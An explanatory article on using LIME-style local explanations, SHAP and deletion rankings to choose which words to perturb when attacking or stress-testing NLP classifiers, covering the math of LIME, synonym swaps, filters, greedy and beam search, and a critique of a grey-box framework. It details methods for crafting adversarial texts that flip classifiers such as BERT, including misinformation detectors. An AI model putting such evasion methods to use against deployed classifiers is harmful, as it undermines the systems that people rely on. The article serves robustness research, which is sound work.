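# Using LIME-style local explanations to choose perturbations for testing NLP model robustness

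## What are local explanations and robustness tests, and why combine them?

Explanation-guided robustness testing is a way to look for errors in programs that process language. A tester takes a text that a model handles correctly, uses an explanation method to estimate which words the answer depended on, and alters those words to see whether the answer changes. The explanation method is often LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME was introduced in 2016 to help people decide whether to trust a model, and other researchers later used its output to choose which words to alter. Most experiments on the combination date from 2020 to 2024 and involve small classifiers, which sort short texts into a few categories.

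### A review and a classifier

A sentiment classifier takes a text and returns a label, such as "positive" or "negative". Behind the label are scores: the model computes a probability for each label and returns the label with the highest one. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, trained such a classifier, a small recurrent neural network, on about 9,000 short film reviews. One of the reviews they tested it on has 12 words:

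"The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality."

The classifier correctly labelled this negative. The researchers' program then changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". The classifier labelled the result positive, although a reader would be very unlikely to take it for praise.

Each of these swaps is a perturbation, a deliberate change to an input. Misspellings, deletions and inserted words are perturbations too. The altered review is an adversarial example, meaning a perturbed input that keeps its correct label but makes the model answer wrongly. A perturbation can easily change the correct label by accident. Jin and colleagues give a case from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. If a kid with a red hat is running, it follows that a kid is running,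 but not that a girl is running. A model that changes its answer when "kid" is swapped for "girl" in the second sentence is therefore correct, and the tester has not found an error.

Researchers usually report two ratios. The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts on which a perturbation makes the model answer wrongly, though papers differ on which texts they count in the denominator. The perturbation rate is the share of a text's words that the perturbation changes. For this review it was 3 in 12, or 25%, compared with an average of 14.9% for the same classifier across the film reviews.

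A local explanation describes why a model gave one particular output for one particular input. For the review above, it could list the 12 words, each with a number for how strongly it pushed the classifier towards or away from "negative". Sorting the words by that number gives a word ranking. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that a feature that matters for one prediction may not matter for the model as a whole, and vice versa. For example, "contrived" might decide how the classifier labels this review but have little effect on the next.

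### Attacks and stress tests

An adversarial attack tries one perturbation after another on a single text and stops if the label flips, so a success proves that a failure exists near that text. A stress test applies a kind of change chosen in advance to many texts and measures how the model's behaviour shifts. With the film classifier, a tester might swap two neighbouring letters in one randomly chosen word of each of a thousand reviews and count how many labels change.

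In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) borrowed the term "stress test" from engineering. They built separate tests for six sources of error they had found in a strong model of the time, including negation and misspelling. The model answered 74.2% of ordinary questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 51.1% when one word in the second sentence was misspelled, and to 39.5% when the researchers added the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to that sentence. Random guessing would give 33%. Because each test isolates one kind of change, a developer can see which kinds lower the model's accuracy.

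*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a toolkit modelled on software testing. Its invariance tests compare a model's output before and after a change that should make no difference, so the tester needs no correct labels. On tweets about airlines, swapping two adjacent characters changed the predictions of five sentiment models in 3.8% to 10.4% of cases, and replacing one place name with another changed them in 6.4% to 20.8%. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts the same perturbation strategies to large language models.

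Researchers' terms do not always follow this division. Naik and colleagues, for example, call the items in their stress tests adversarial examples. *Beyond Leaderboards*, a survey by Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), separates the terms more firmly. It defines adversarial data as data designed to minimise a model's performance without causing difficulty for humans, and a stress test as a controlled evaluation of one type of reasoning or linguistic ability. The survey also defines robustness relative to a method of altering the data. A model is robust against that method if it performs about as well on the altered data as on the original, so it makes little sense to call a model robust without naming the method.

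Attacks and stress tests can give very different impressions of the same sort of model. The attack in *Is BERT Really Robust?* cut the accuracy of BERT, Google's pretrained language model, from 86.0% to 11.5% on film reviews, whereas CheckList's typos changed only 5.2% of a BERT sentiment classifier's predictions. These figures aren't directly comparable because the texts and perturbations differ. The methods also differ, since an attack searches for changes that make the model fail, while a stress test measures how often a chosen type of change does so.

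Word rankings are useful mainly to attackers, who have to choose which word to change. Naik and colleagues wanted an average, so they could pick the word to misspell at random.

### What the tester can see

How to find the influential words depends on how much of the model is open to view. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *LimeAttack*, distinguish three levels of access:

- Access to the model's internals, or the white-box setting. The tester can compute gradients, which measure how sensitive the score is to small changes in each word's numerical representation.
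- Score access. The tester sees the probabilities or confidence scores and nothing of the machinery behind them.
- Label-only access, which papers call the hard-label setting. The tester sees "negative" or "positive" and no more.

Commercial services sometimes return a score as well as a label. Some of the CheckList tests on three commercial sentiment services relied on this to look for shifts of more than 0.1 in the sentiment score. Zhu and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they argue that label-only access is the realistic one because companies offer their models through interfaces that hide the rest. Still, a tester cannot count on getting scores, and usually cannot make unlimited calls. The query budget is the number of times the tester may call the model for one text. Zhu and colleagues set it at 100 in their main experiments, and mention that Hugging Face, which hosts models,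 typically limited its free service to 200 calls a minute.

The level of access matters because the simplest way to rank words, deletion ranking, requires the model's scores. It removes one word at a time and records how far the score changes. Suppose the classifier gives the film review a score of 0.93 for "negative" (the figures here are invented). The score falls to 0.64 without "contrived" and to 0.92 without "cast", so "contrived" matters far more. Removing one word rarely changes the label, so a tester who sees only labels would get "negative" all three times and couldn't tell which word matters more.

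LIME gets around this by removing several words at once, in many random combinations, and fitting a simple model to the resulting outputs. Some combinations flip the label, and the pattern of flips carries information about individual words. The original 2016 definition of LIME already allowed the explained output to be either a probability or a yes-or-no value.

### Why rank the words first

Testers need the ranking because a text has too many altered versions to try them all. Jin and colleagues considered up to 50 replacements for each word, and their film reviews averaged 20 words. With 50 replacements, each position can hold 51 different words, so a 20-word review has 51^20 versions, or about 10^34. Testing them all at a million calls a second would take more than 10^20 years. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the general formula for the number of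 altered versions as (T + 1)^W − 1, where W is the number of words in the text and T is the number of possible replacements for each word.

Most methods therefore work in two stages. They first rank the words by estimated influence. Then, starting with the top word, they try each replacement and keep the one that lowers the correct label's score the most, continuing down the ranking until the label flips or the words run out. Without scores, the second stage needs another way to choose which replacement to keep. For the 20-word review, a deletion ranking takes 20 calls beyond the first one, and the replacements take at most 20 × 50 = 1,000. A greedy search with no ranking tests every replacement for every word not yet changed before each change, which can take up to 10,500 calls. Real attacks need far fewer because filters for grammar and meaning discard many candidates and the search often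 succeeds early. Against BERT, the two-stage attack averaged 166 calls per film review.

Fixing the order of the words in advance reduces the number of calls to the model, but it misses some combinations that a wider search would find. When Yoo and colleagues attacked a BERT model on Yelp restaurant and business reviews under one set of rules, a search with a deletion ranking succeeded on 33.7% of texts with an average of 189 calls. Greedy search without a ranking reached 39.5% with 810 calls, and the most successful method, a population-based search, reached 47.2% with more than 20,000.

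A ranking is almost pointless when there are few altered versions to search. The figure of 10^34 assumes a generous supply of synonyms. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, examined a stricter rule from the same benchmark, which allows a replacement only if its word vector is very close to the original's. Under that rule, the average word in the vocabulary had 0.72 permitted replacements, and words with at least one averaged 2.63. If five of the 20 words in a review had three replacements each, there would be 4^5 − 1 = 1,023 altered versions, few enough for a tester to try them all.

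### From trusting a model to attacking it

The idea that explanations can expose a model's weaknesses dates back to LIME's introduction in 2016. Ribeiro and colleagues applied the method to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the explanation gave high weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the "Atheism" class. The classifier had learned a coincidence in the data, which its accuracy score did not reveal. The example did not include a test on altered posts, but deleting the header would probably change some predictions.

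Text attacks developed separately from local explanations and ranked words by deleting or masking them. *Is BERT Really Robust?* introduced TextFooler, which became the usual point of comparison. It scores a word's importance by deleting the word and measuring how much the current label's score falls. If the deletion flips the label, it adds the rise in the new label's score, which ranks such words higher.

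Deletion requires one call to the target model per word, and the first explainer-based attacks were designed to avoid these calls. In *Explain2Attack*, Hossam, Le and colleagues (2020) trained a separate network on texts from a related domain to pick out the words that best predict a label, then used its output to rank the words of the texts under attack. Ranking then needs no calls to the target, provided that the two domains are similar enough. Their explainer was not LIME. According to Zhu and colleagues, Chai and colleagues had by 2023 replaced deletion with local explanation methods, still with access to the model's scores. Zhu and colleagues saw no significant advantage over deletion in that setting and instead used LIME in the label-only setting, where deletion is of little use.

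All of this work assumes that changing the words a model relies on most is most likely to expose a weakness. Chiramal and Soh (2025) state this almost in those terms in *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI*. In their example, "possibility of bankruptcy. lack of assurance. Poor stability.", LIME gave high weight to "poor" and "possibility". After they replaced "Poor" with "inadequate", a BERT model labelled the text positive with 80.1% confidence, while DistilBERT, a smaller relative, kept the correct label. This single example cannot show that the assumption holds generally, and its result differed between the two models.

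The assumption is plausible, but LIME and deletion both estimate the effect of removing a word, whereas the tester usually replaces it with a synonym. A model may depend heavily on "contrived" and treat "engineered" the same way, in which case the top-ranked word is a poor target. Some attacks try to account for this by multiplying the effect of masking a word by the largest score change that any of its replacements produces. They then have to try the replacements before ranking the words, so the ranking saves much less computation.

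How much ranking words improves on picking them at random depends on how the comparison is set up. When Jin and colleagues chose words at random and held the perturbation rate fixed, BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell only to 68.3%, against 11.5% with the ranking. Yoo and colleagues also used a random order but let the program continue through the whole text, and its success rate came within five percentage points of the deletion ranking's in 12 of 15 comparisons. The limit on changes is the most likely reason for the difference. A program that may alter only one word in six has to target the sensitive words, whereas one with no limit will reach them eventually.

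## How does LIME score the words of a text?

Deletion ranking misses words that can stand in for one another. Suppose a sentiment model gives "great and wonderful film" a positive score of 0.95. Deleting either adjective alone leaves the score at 0.95, but deleting both lowers it to 0.40. Deletion ranking therefore gives both adjectives 0, the same as "and" and "film", even though they are the only words that affect the score.

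LIME makes copies of the text, each with a random combination of words masked. The tested model's score drops on the copies that lack both adjectives. LIME fits a linear formula, called the surrogate model, to the tested model's scores on all the copies, and the formula's coefficients are the word scores.

### Making and scoring the masked copies

The public LIME package first splits the text into words. According to its documentation, it splits by default at any run of characters other than letters, digits and underscores. This turns "isn't" into two words, "isn" and "t", which matters when testing how a model handles negation.

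By default, the package also treats every occurrence of a word as the same word. If "good" appears ten times, a masked copy contains either all ten or none. Another setting scores each position separately and replaces removed words with a placeholder. The documentation advises using it only if the classifier takes word order into account. BERT and later language models do, so people testing them have good reason to change the default.

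*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how LIME chooses which words to remove. For a text with d distinct words, LIME draws a number s between 1 and d, each equally likely, and then removes s words at random. For the 12-word film review that ends "estranged from reality", the average copy is missing 6.5 words. About one copy in 12 is missing only one word, and about one in 12 has no words left.

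LIME makes 5,000 copies of the text by default, the same number Ribeiro and colleagues used when they timed the method. A twelve-word text has only 2^12 = 4,096 patterns of present and absent words, so many of the copies are duplicates.

The tested model then scores every copy, and LIME records the probability the model gives to one chosen label. If the tester can see only the predicted labels, LIME records 1 when the model predicts the chosen label and 0 when it doesn't. If several labels are of interest, LIME repeats the fit for each.

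These settings vary from tool to tool. Interpreto, another library for explaining language models, makes 100 copies by default and masks with a probability of 0.5. If it masks each word independently, only about 0.3% of the copies of a 12-word text lack exactly one word, compared with 8.3% under LIME's scheme. By default, Interpreto also explains logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. Two programs that are both described as running LIME can therefore rank the words of the same text differently, so a test report should name the program and its settings.

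### Weighting the copies and fitting the surrogate

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of a text as the surrogate g that makes the following sum as small as possible:

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the tested model, L measures how badly g imitates it on the masked copies, π is a weight that favours copies close to the original, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For text, L is a weighted squared error, summed over the masked copies:

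L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The symbol z stands for the text of a copy, and z′ for the same copy written as a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every word still present. The surrogate is linear:

g(z′) = β₀ + Σ βⱼ z′ⱼ

Each word j has one coefficient, βⱼ. The intercept β₀ is the surrogate's score for an empty text.

The weight comes from an exponential kernel, a function that shrinks quickly as the copy gets further from the original:

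π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

D is the cosine distance between the copy and the original, and σ is the kernel width. Mardaoui and Garreau show that for masked copies the distance depends only on s/d, the share of words removed: D = 1 − √(1 − s/d). Their version of the kernel, which follows the public code, divides by 2σ² instead of σ². With the default width, a copy of the 12-word review has a weight of 0.99 if one word is missing, 0.50 if six are, 0.14 if nine are and 0.02 if eleven are.

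The default width is easy to get wrong. The package documentation gives it as 25 for text, but the code first multiplies the cosine distance by 100, so the width is 0.25 on the ordinary scale from 0 to 1. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, report running the official code with its default parameters but give the width as 0.75. The documentation uses that number only for tabular data, where the default is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. Setting the text explainer's width to 0.75 would give a copy missing one of 12 words a weight of about 0.0000001, so the fit would depend almost entirely on the unaltered text.

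The paper and the code also penalise complexity in different ways. Ribeiro and colleagues limited the surrogate to K words, which they chose with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero. They then fitted those words by least squares. The public code uses ridge regression, which adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the error and so shrinks all of them a little. The code sets λ to 1 and returns ten words unless the user raises the limit, which is necessary to rank every word in a longer text.

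Mardaoui and Garreau point out that with 5,000 copies and a few dozen words, the ridge penalty has so little effect that it can be treated as zero. It matters a great deal when there are few copies. Zhu and colleagues, who had a budget of 100 calls, made only as many masked copies as the text has tokens (words or pieces of words). Their surrogate has one coefficient per word plus an intercept, so there are too few copies to determine all the coefficients. Different linear formulas fit the data equally well, and the penalty determines which one is chosen.

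### Reading a coefficient

Each adjective in "great and wonderful film" can be present or absent, which gives four combinations. An ordinary least-squares fit to those four, with equal weights and no penalty, gives an intercept of 0.5375 and a coefficient of 0.275 for each adjective.

| "great" | "wonderful" | Model's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.95 | 1.0875 |
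| present | absent | 0.95 | 0.8125 |
| absent | present | 0.95 | 0.8125 |
| absent | absent | 0.40 | 0.5375 |

Because the four combinations are balanced, the coefficient of "great" is the average score with the word minus the average score without it, which is 0.95 − 0.675 = 0.275. This equals the average effect of adding "great" across the two contexts. Adding it doesn't change the score when "wonderful" is present and raises the score by 0.55 when "wonderful" is missing, so the average effect is (0 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.275.

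A coefficient has the same units as the score LIME explains, so if that score is a probability, 0.275 means 27.5 percentage points. A positive coefficient means the score for the chosen label tends to be higher when the word is present, and a negative one means it tends to be lower. With two labels, explaining the other label reverses every sign. The LIME package sorts words by the absolute size of their coefficients, which mixes words that support the label with words that oppose it. An attacker trying to change the label will usually want only the words that support it.

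The table shows that deleting "great" from the full phrase lowers the surrogate's score by 0.275 but leaves the model's score unchanged, so the word's weight is not a forecast of how deleting it will affect the model. The surrogate is linear and gives each word one fixed effect, while in the model the effect of each adjective depends on whether the other is present. The surrogate also gives the full phrase a score of 1.0875, which is above the maximum probability of 1.

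A tester can spot a poor fit of this kind by checking the surrogate's R² and its prediction for the original text, which the package returns along with the coefficients. R² is the share of the variation in the model's scores that the surrogate reproduces, and in this example it is 0.67. A low R² is a reason to doubt the coefficients, although a high one does not prove that they lead the tester to the right words.

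### What the coefficients converge to

LIME draws its masked copies at random, so two runs on the same text give slightly different coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau studied models that take a text as a TF-IDF vector, which gives each word a number that is higher if the word is frequent in the text and rare in the wider collection. They proved that if such a model's scores are bounded, the coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of copies grows. Those values depend on the model, the text and the kernel width.

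When the kernel is very wide, all copies weigh about the same and the result is easy to interpret. Up to a constant factor and small errors of order 1/d, the coefficient of word j is

E[f | word j present] − (1/d) Σ E[f | word k present]

where E means the average over masked copies and the sum runs over the other words. A word scores highly if the copies that contain it have higher scores than the copies that contain a typical other word. This is the same averaging over contexts as in the four-row table, extended to every mask that LIME can draw.

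When LIME scores all four words of "great and wonderful film", the coefficients depend on the kernel width. At the default width, each adjective has a coefficient of 0.198, and "and" and "film" have 0.043 each. With a very wide kernel, the adjectives rise to 0.321 and the other two words to 0.046. The model ignores "and" and "film", but their coefficients are not zero because copies that lack "film" have usually lost other words too, so they are more likely to lack both adjectives. The surrogate cannot represent a drop that happens only when both adjectives are missing, and it assigns a little of that drop to the neutral words.

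With a very narrow kernel, by contrast, only the original and the copies that lack one word would carry any real weight. A linear formula can fit those few texts exactly, and, apart from the effect of the penalty, its coefficients then equal the deletion scores, which are 0 for all four words. The width therefore determines how far LIME departs from deletion ranking. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it and call the default unsatisfactory in many respects. In one of their examples, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

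Text length also changes the result. At the default kernel width, "great" scores 0.155 higher than "film" in the four-word phrase. If the phrase were part of a very long text of otherwise neutral words, the gap would be about 0.20. With a very wide kernel, it would be 0.275 at any length.

Longer texts also need more copies for the coefficients to stabilize. The number of copies the proof requires grows with the ninth power of d and with e^(10/σ²), where σ is the width on the ordinary scale. At the default of 0.25, the exponential alone is about 10^69, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a run of 5,000 copies. The bound is almost certainly far too pessimistic. When Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times with default settings on texts with 29 and 35 distinct words, the coefficients were close to the predicted values.

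Those experiments used models so simple that the right answer was known in advance. One was a small decision tree that returns 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gave all three words clearly higher coefficients than the rest, and "food" had the highest. For a long text and a very wide kernel, the formulas give a coefficient of about 0.7 for "food" and about 0.2 for each of the other two.

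The gap between relevant and irrelevant words shrinks when the model's rule involves more words. If a model returns 1 only when p particular words are all present, then under the same conditions the coefficient of each of those words exceeds those of the irrelevant words by 6 / ((p + 1)(p + 2)). The gap is 1 for a single word, 0.5 for two and 0.14 for five. A model that relies on a long combination of words will therefore produce several small coefficients, which are harder to distinguish from sampling noise, even if removing any one of the words would flip the answer.

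For a linear model, Mardaoui and Garreau found that a word's LIME coefficient is about 1.36 times the product of its coefficient in the model and its TF-IDF value. The factor is the same for every word, so LIME ranks the words in the same order as these products. Mardaoui and Garreau also proved that the LIME coefficients for the sum of two models are the sums of the coefficients for each. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so its explanation is the average of its trees' explanations.

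These results show that LIME does not fail on models that are already easy to interpret, but they do not show that it picks out the right words for BERT, whose scores on heavily masked text may be erratic.

### How SHAP differs

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods that divide a prediction among the words using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and showed that LIME's linear surrogate and the Shapley calculation both describe the prediction as a base value plus one number per word.

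To find a word's Shapley value, imagine adding the words to an empty text one at a time, in random order, and recording how much the score rises when that word arrives. The Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders. For M words,

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where S runs over every set of words that leaves out word i, and |S| is the number of words in it. In the example, "great" arrives before "wonderful" in half of the orders and raises the score by 0.55. In the other half it raises the score by 0. Its Shapley value is 0.275, as in the unweighted fit. "And" and "film" never change the score, so they get exactly 0, unlike in LIME.

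Lundberg and Lee proved that, among all explanations of this additive form, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions:

- Local accuracy. The base value and the word scores add up to the model's actual score for the text. Here 0.40 + 0.275 + 0.275 = 0.95, whereas the unweighted surrogate overshot to 1.0875.
- Missingness. A feature that is absent from the input gets a score of 0.
- Consistency. If a model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, the word's score does not fall.

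Lundberg and Lee conclude that LIME's usual settings, which they call heuristic, must violate local accuracy, consistency or both. Consistency is more useful for choosing words to perturb, because a ranking depends on how words compare and can be sound even if the scores add up to the wrong total. None of the conditions addresses the effect of replacing a word with a synonym.

The conditions also don't define what it means for a word to be absent. Lundberg and Lee define the score of a partial text as the model's average score over inputs that share the remaining words. That average is hard to compute, and the SHAP baseline in *LIME-LLM* deletes tokens instead. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that, in general, the correctness of the result depends on how absence is defined. The objection to LIME that the model never saw such broken sentences in training therefore also applies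 to SHAP scores computed from deletions.

Kernel SHAP, the version closest to LIME, gets Shapley values from a linear regression. It drops the complexity penalty and replaces LIME's exponential kernel with the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)]

where k is the number of words still present and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from M. For the 12-word review, a copy with one word missing has a weight of 0.083, and so does a copy with only one word left. A copy with six words has a weight of 0.0003. LIME treats a nearly empty text as far from the original and almost ignores it, while Kernel SHAP counts it as heavily as a nearly complete one. Such texts show what a word does on its own, and in the running example that is the only situation in which "great" matters.

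The formula gives infinite weight to the full text and the empty text, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on both. Programs either enforce these matches as constraints or replace the infinite weight with a large number, such as a million.

This change of kernel alters the explanations in practice. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared the Shapley kernel with LIME's exponential one and found that they divide non-linear effects among the features quite differently. Redundant adjectives produce one such effect. Both kernels would give the same coefficients for a model that added up a fixed contribution from each word.

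An exact calculation needs the model's score on all 2^M masked copies. That is 4,096 calls for 12 words, which is fewer than LIME's default of 5,000, but more than a million for 20 words and about 10^30 for 100. Kernel SHAP therefore samples masks for all but the shortest texts. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) notes that each sampled mask helps to estimate every word's score, so the method uses calls efficiently. In the earlier comparison of kernels, regression was much more accurate than averaging over a small sample of orders, both for a decision tree with 10 features and for one that used 3 of 100 features.

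Sampling brings back some of the randomness that the exact values avoid. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for computing Shapley values, notes that masks with the same number of words should have equal weight but can easily get different weights by chance, and it includes a correction for this.

Deletion ranking needs far fewer calls than either method, only 12 beyond the first for the film review. Whether 5,000 calls are practical depends on where the model runs. On a laptop in 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds. At Hugging Face's free limit of 200 calls a minute, the same explanation would take 25 minutes.

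## How does a word ranking become a test case?

A tester can turn a LIME ranking into a test case by using it in place of the deletion ranking in TextFooler's two-stage search. With score access, the steps are:

1. Choose texts that the model labels correctly. A text it already gets wrong would count as a failure that no perturbation caused.
2. Run LIME on each text to explain the score of the correct label.
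3. Drop function words, such as "the" and "when", from the ranking.
4. Take the words with the largest positive coefficients, which support the correct label.
5. Generate candidate changes for the top word.
6. Filter out candidates that break the grammar or alter the meaning.
7. Query the model with each remaining candidate and keep the one that lowers the correct label's score the most. If several candidates flip the label, keep the one closest in meaning to the original.
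8. Repeat steps 5 to 7 for the next word. Stop when the label flips or when the words, the permitted changes or the query budget run out.

Jin and colleagues leave function words unchanged to avoid damaging the grammar, but their list of function words includes "none". A test built on that list would never change the negation in "None of the jokes work", so a tester interested in negation should edit the list first. They also filter out function words only after ranking every word. Four of the 12 words in the "contrived situations" review are function words, so a deletion ranking would waste four model calls.

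With LIME's default of 5,000 masked copies, the explanation usually takes far more computation than the search. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) used only 500 in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*. In their initial trials, the reduction barely affected attacks on shorter texts, but they warn that it may matter for longer ones.

### Kinds of change

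A synonym swap tests whether the model responds to a word's meaning or only to that particular word. One source of synonyms is WordNet, a lexical database of English. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) points out that attacks using such databases often cannot identify which sense of a word applies, so the replacements can read strangely. Another source is word embeddings, which represent words as vectors and place words used in similar contexts close together. Ordinary embeddings therefore put "fast" near "slow". TextFooler uses embeddings adjusted by counter-fitting, which pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart.

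A masked language model, such as BERT, can propose replacements by predicting which words fit a given position. Its proposals suit the context better than those from a fixed synonym list, but they may reverse the meaning, since "terrible" fits the gap in "a ___ film" as well as "great" does. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) therefore uses synonym dictionaries to remove antonyms. It also leaves the original word in place during prediction, which gives closer substitutes and lets the language model run only once per text. Fazla and colleagues used a masked language model's proposals without checking that each new word kept the old one's meaning, and human judges found that only 7% of a sample of the altered texts preserved the original meaning.

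Misspellings test whether the model handles errors that a reader would easily correct. A program can generate them by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or by using a common mistake such as "acheive". LIME's scores probably suit misspellings better than synonyms, because a misspelling can make a word unrecognisable to the model, which resembles masking it.

Deletion is the closest match to what LIME measures, but it can remove the reason for the correct label. If a review's only criticism is the word "dull", deleting that word leaves no basis for the negative label. Deletion can also make a sentence ungrammatical. Fazla and colleagues allowed deletions and suspect that these contributed to the altered texts that judges called nonsensical.

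Insertion keeps every original word and tests whether added words change the model's prediction. *BAE* (2020) describes an attack that uses a masked language model to insert a word before or after an important word, replace the important word, or do both. For insertion, the ranking determines where the new word goes. LIME's coefficients do not estimate the new word's effect, because LIME only removes words.

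### Filters

Jin and colleagues' TextFooler filters its candidate synonyms in three steps. It first requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the vectors of the old and new words. It then keeps only replacements with the same part of speech. Last, it uses a sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into a vector, to compare the texts before and after the change, and discards the candidate if their similarity is below a set minimum.

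The published pseudocode for TextFooler compares each candidate with the partly altered text from the previous step, so several small shifts in meaning could add up without any one of them failing the check. Comparing every candidate with the original text avoids this.

Many tests also limit the number of words that may change. Zhu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changes less than 10% of the words, which allows one change in a 20-word review. Roth and colleagues describe an attack on sentiment classifiers that does not change negations or any word it identifies as expressing sentiment. This helps preserve the correct label, but it rules out many of the words LIME is likely to rank highest.

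The strictness of the filters can matter more than the search. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) used human ratings to set stricter thresholds for TextFooler, 0.9 for word similarity and 0.98 for sentence similarity, and added a grammar checker. TextFooler's success rate against BERT on film reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. Removing one filter at a time raised the rate to 52.9% without the word-similarity filter, 28.7% without the sentence-similarity filter, and 11.6% without the grammar checker.

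Different filters can also make a weaker search look stronger. TextFooler had a higher published success rate than an earlier genetic algorithm, which evolves a population of altered texts. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches TextFooler's original filters, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 95.0% of film reviews and TextFooler's search on 91.1%. However, the genetic algorithm needed over 40 times as many calls to the model. A comparison of word rankings therefore needs identical filters.

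### Greedy search and beam search

The procedure above is greedy because it keeps only one altered text after each step. It can miss a failure when either of two words is enough to support the prediction, as in "great and wonderful film", where the score drops only if both adjectives are removed. Suppose that replacing an adjective has the same effect as deleting it. LIME ranks both adjectives highly, but TextFooler keeps a replacement only if it lowers the score. It replaces "great", restores it because the score doesn't drop, and then does the same with "wonderful". The test finds no failure, although changing both words would flip the label.

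Beam search keeps several partly altered texts at once, so it can retain a change that has no effect alone and combine it with a later one. At each step, the program tries new candidate changes on each retained text, scores the results and keeps the best few. In the version by Fazla and colleagues, the program may leave a word unchanged at any step, which avoids unnecessary edits. If it retains two texts and tries six candidates for each, every further word requires up to 12 model calls. Once the program has found a set number of texts that flip the label, it returns the one most similar to the original.

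Without a ranking, beam search considers every word at each step. In experiments by Yoo and colleagues with BERT and Yelp reviews, keeping eight texts at each step instead of one raised the success rate by about three percentage points but required almost seven times as many calls. The larger benefit over a ranked search was changing fewer words. Beam search changed 3.2% of the words on average and unranked greedy search changed 3.4%, compared with 6.9% for the search that used the deletion ranking. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranked greedy search for longer ones.

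Beam search is harder when the model returns only labels, because the tester has no scores to show which altered texts are closest to changing the label. Zhu and colleagues fill the beam in equal parts with the texts most similar to the original, those least similar to it, and a random selection of the rest. On film reviews, this mixture succeeded more often than any of the three selection rules alone. Its successful attacks changed only about one word per review, however, so the beam had little opportunity to combine changes.

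### The grey-box framework

The framework that Chiramal and Soh published in 2025 follows the procedure closely. They ran LIME on a pretrained transformer, the type of network that includes BERT, and replaced high-ranking words with synonyms from WordNet. The program tested every version with one changed word before versions with more.

Chiramal and Soh assume that the tester knows little about the target model, so the search runs on stand-in models. They call these surrogates, but they are full classifiers, not linear surrogates like LIME's. If an altered text changes the label assigned by at least half the stand-ins, the tester tries it on the target. The stand-ins and targets were public models from Hugging Face, including BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and Funnel.

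The program generated 12 versions of the main example, "possibility of bankruptcy. lack of assurance. Poor stability.", each with one word changed. Eleven changed BERT's label from negative to positive, four changed Funnel's, one changed RoBERTa's and none changed DistilBERT's. The appendix lists eight of the versions. One of these replaces "Poor" with "poor" rather than with a synonym, and it still flipped one model's label.

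The most successful replacement was "short", which flipped the labels of BERT and ELECTRA. Chiramal and Soh then tried "short stability" on three target models, and all three labelled the text positive: XLM-RoBERTa with 50.2% confidence, RoBERTa with 91.4% and Funnel with 67.3%. They present this as evidence that an attack found on some models transfers to others. But RoBERTa and Funnel had already been included in the test of the 12 versions. The only version that worked on RoBERTa in that test had a confidence of 91%, so it was probably "short". If so, XLM-RoBERTa is the only new model in the transfer test, and its confidence was barely above 50%.

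Chiramal and Soh report successes on only two other texts. A loan assessment's classification changed from negative to positive when "poor credit history" became "short credit history", which is arguably a different fact about the applicant. A film review's classification changed when "bore all the rest" became "yield all the rest", which is unnatural English. They used a film review dataset with 25,000 test texts but give no success rate for it.

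The experiment also lacked a comparison with words that LIME ranked low. This comparison is needed because the label could flip without any change to the word that Chiramal and Soh replaced. In the paper's bankruptcy example, they replaced "Poor", but an older method, PWWS, succeeded by changing "possibility", "lack" and "assurance" instead. Their examples show that the procedure can find failures, but not that LIME's ranking helped to find them.

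### Testing the ranking against controls

To check whether the ranking helps, a tester can run three versions of the same test on each text. The first changes the top-ranked words, the second changes randomly chosen content words (those left after removing function words), and the third changes the bottom-ranked content words, whose coefficients are closest to zero.

Random controls are common in related work. *MASE* (2025) presents another explanation method and includes a random word order as a baseline because any effective explanation should beat it. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) describes a way to detect adversarial texts and uses randomly selected words to separate the effect of choosing important words from the effect of masking any words. Zhu and colleagues ran a random control for LIME.

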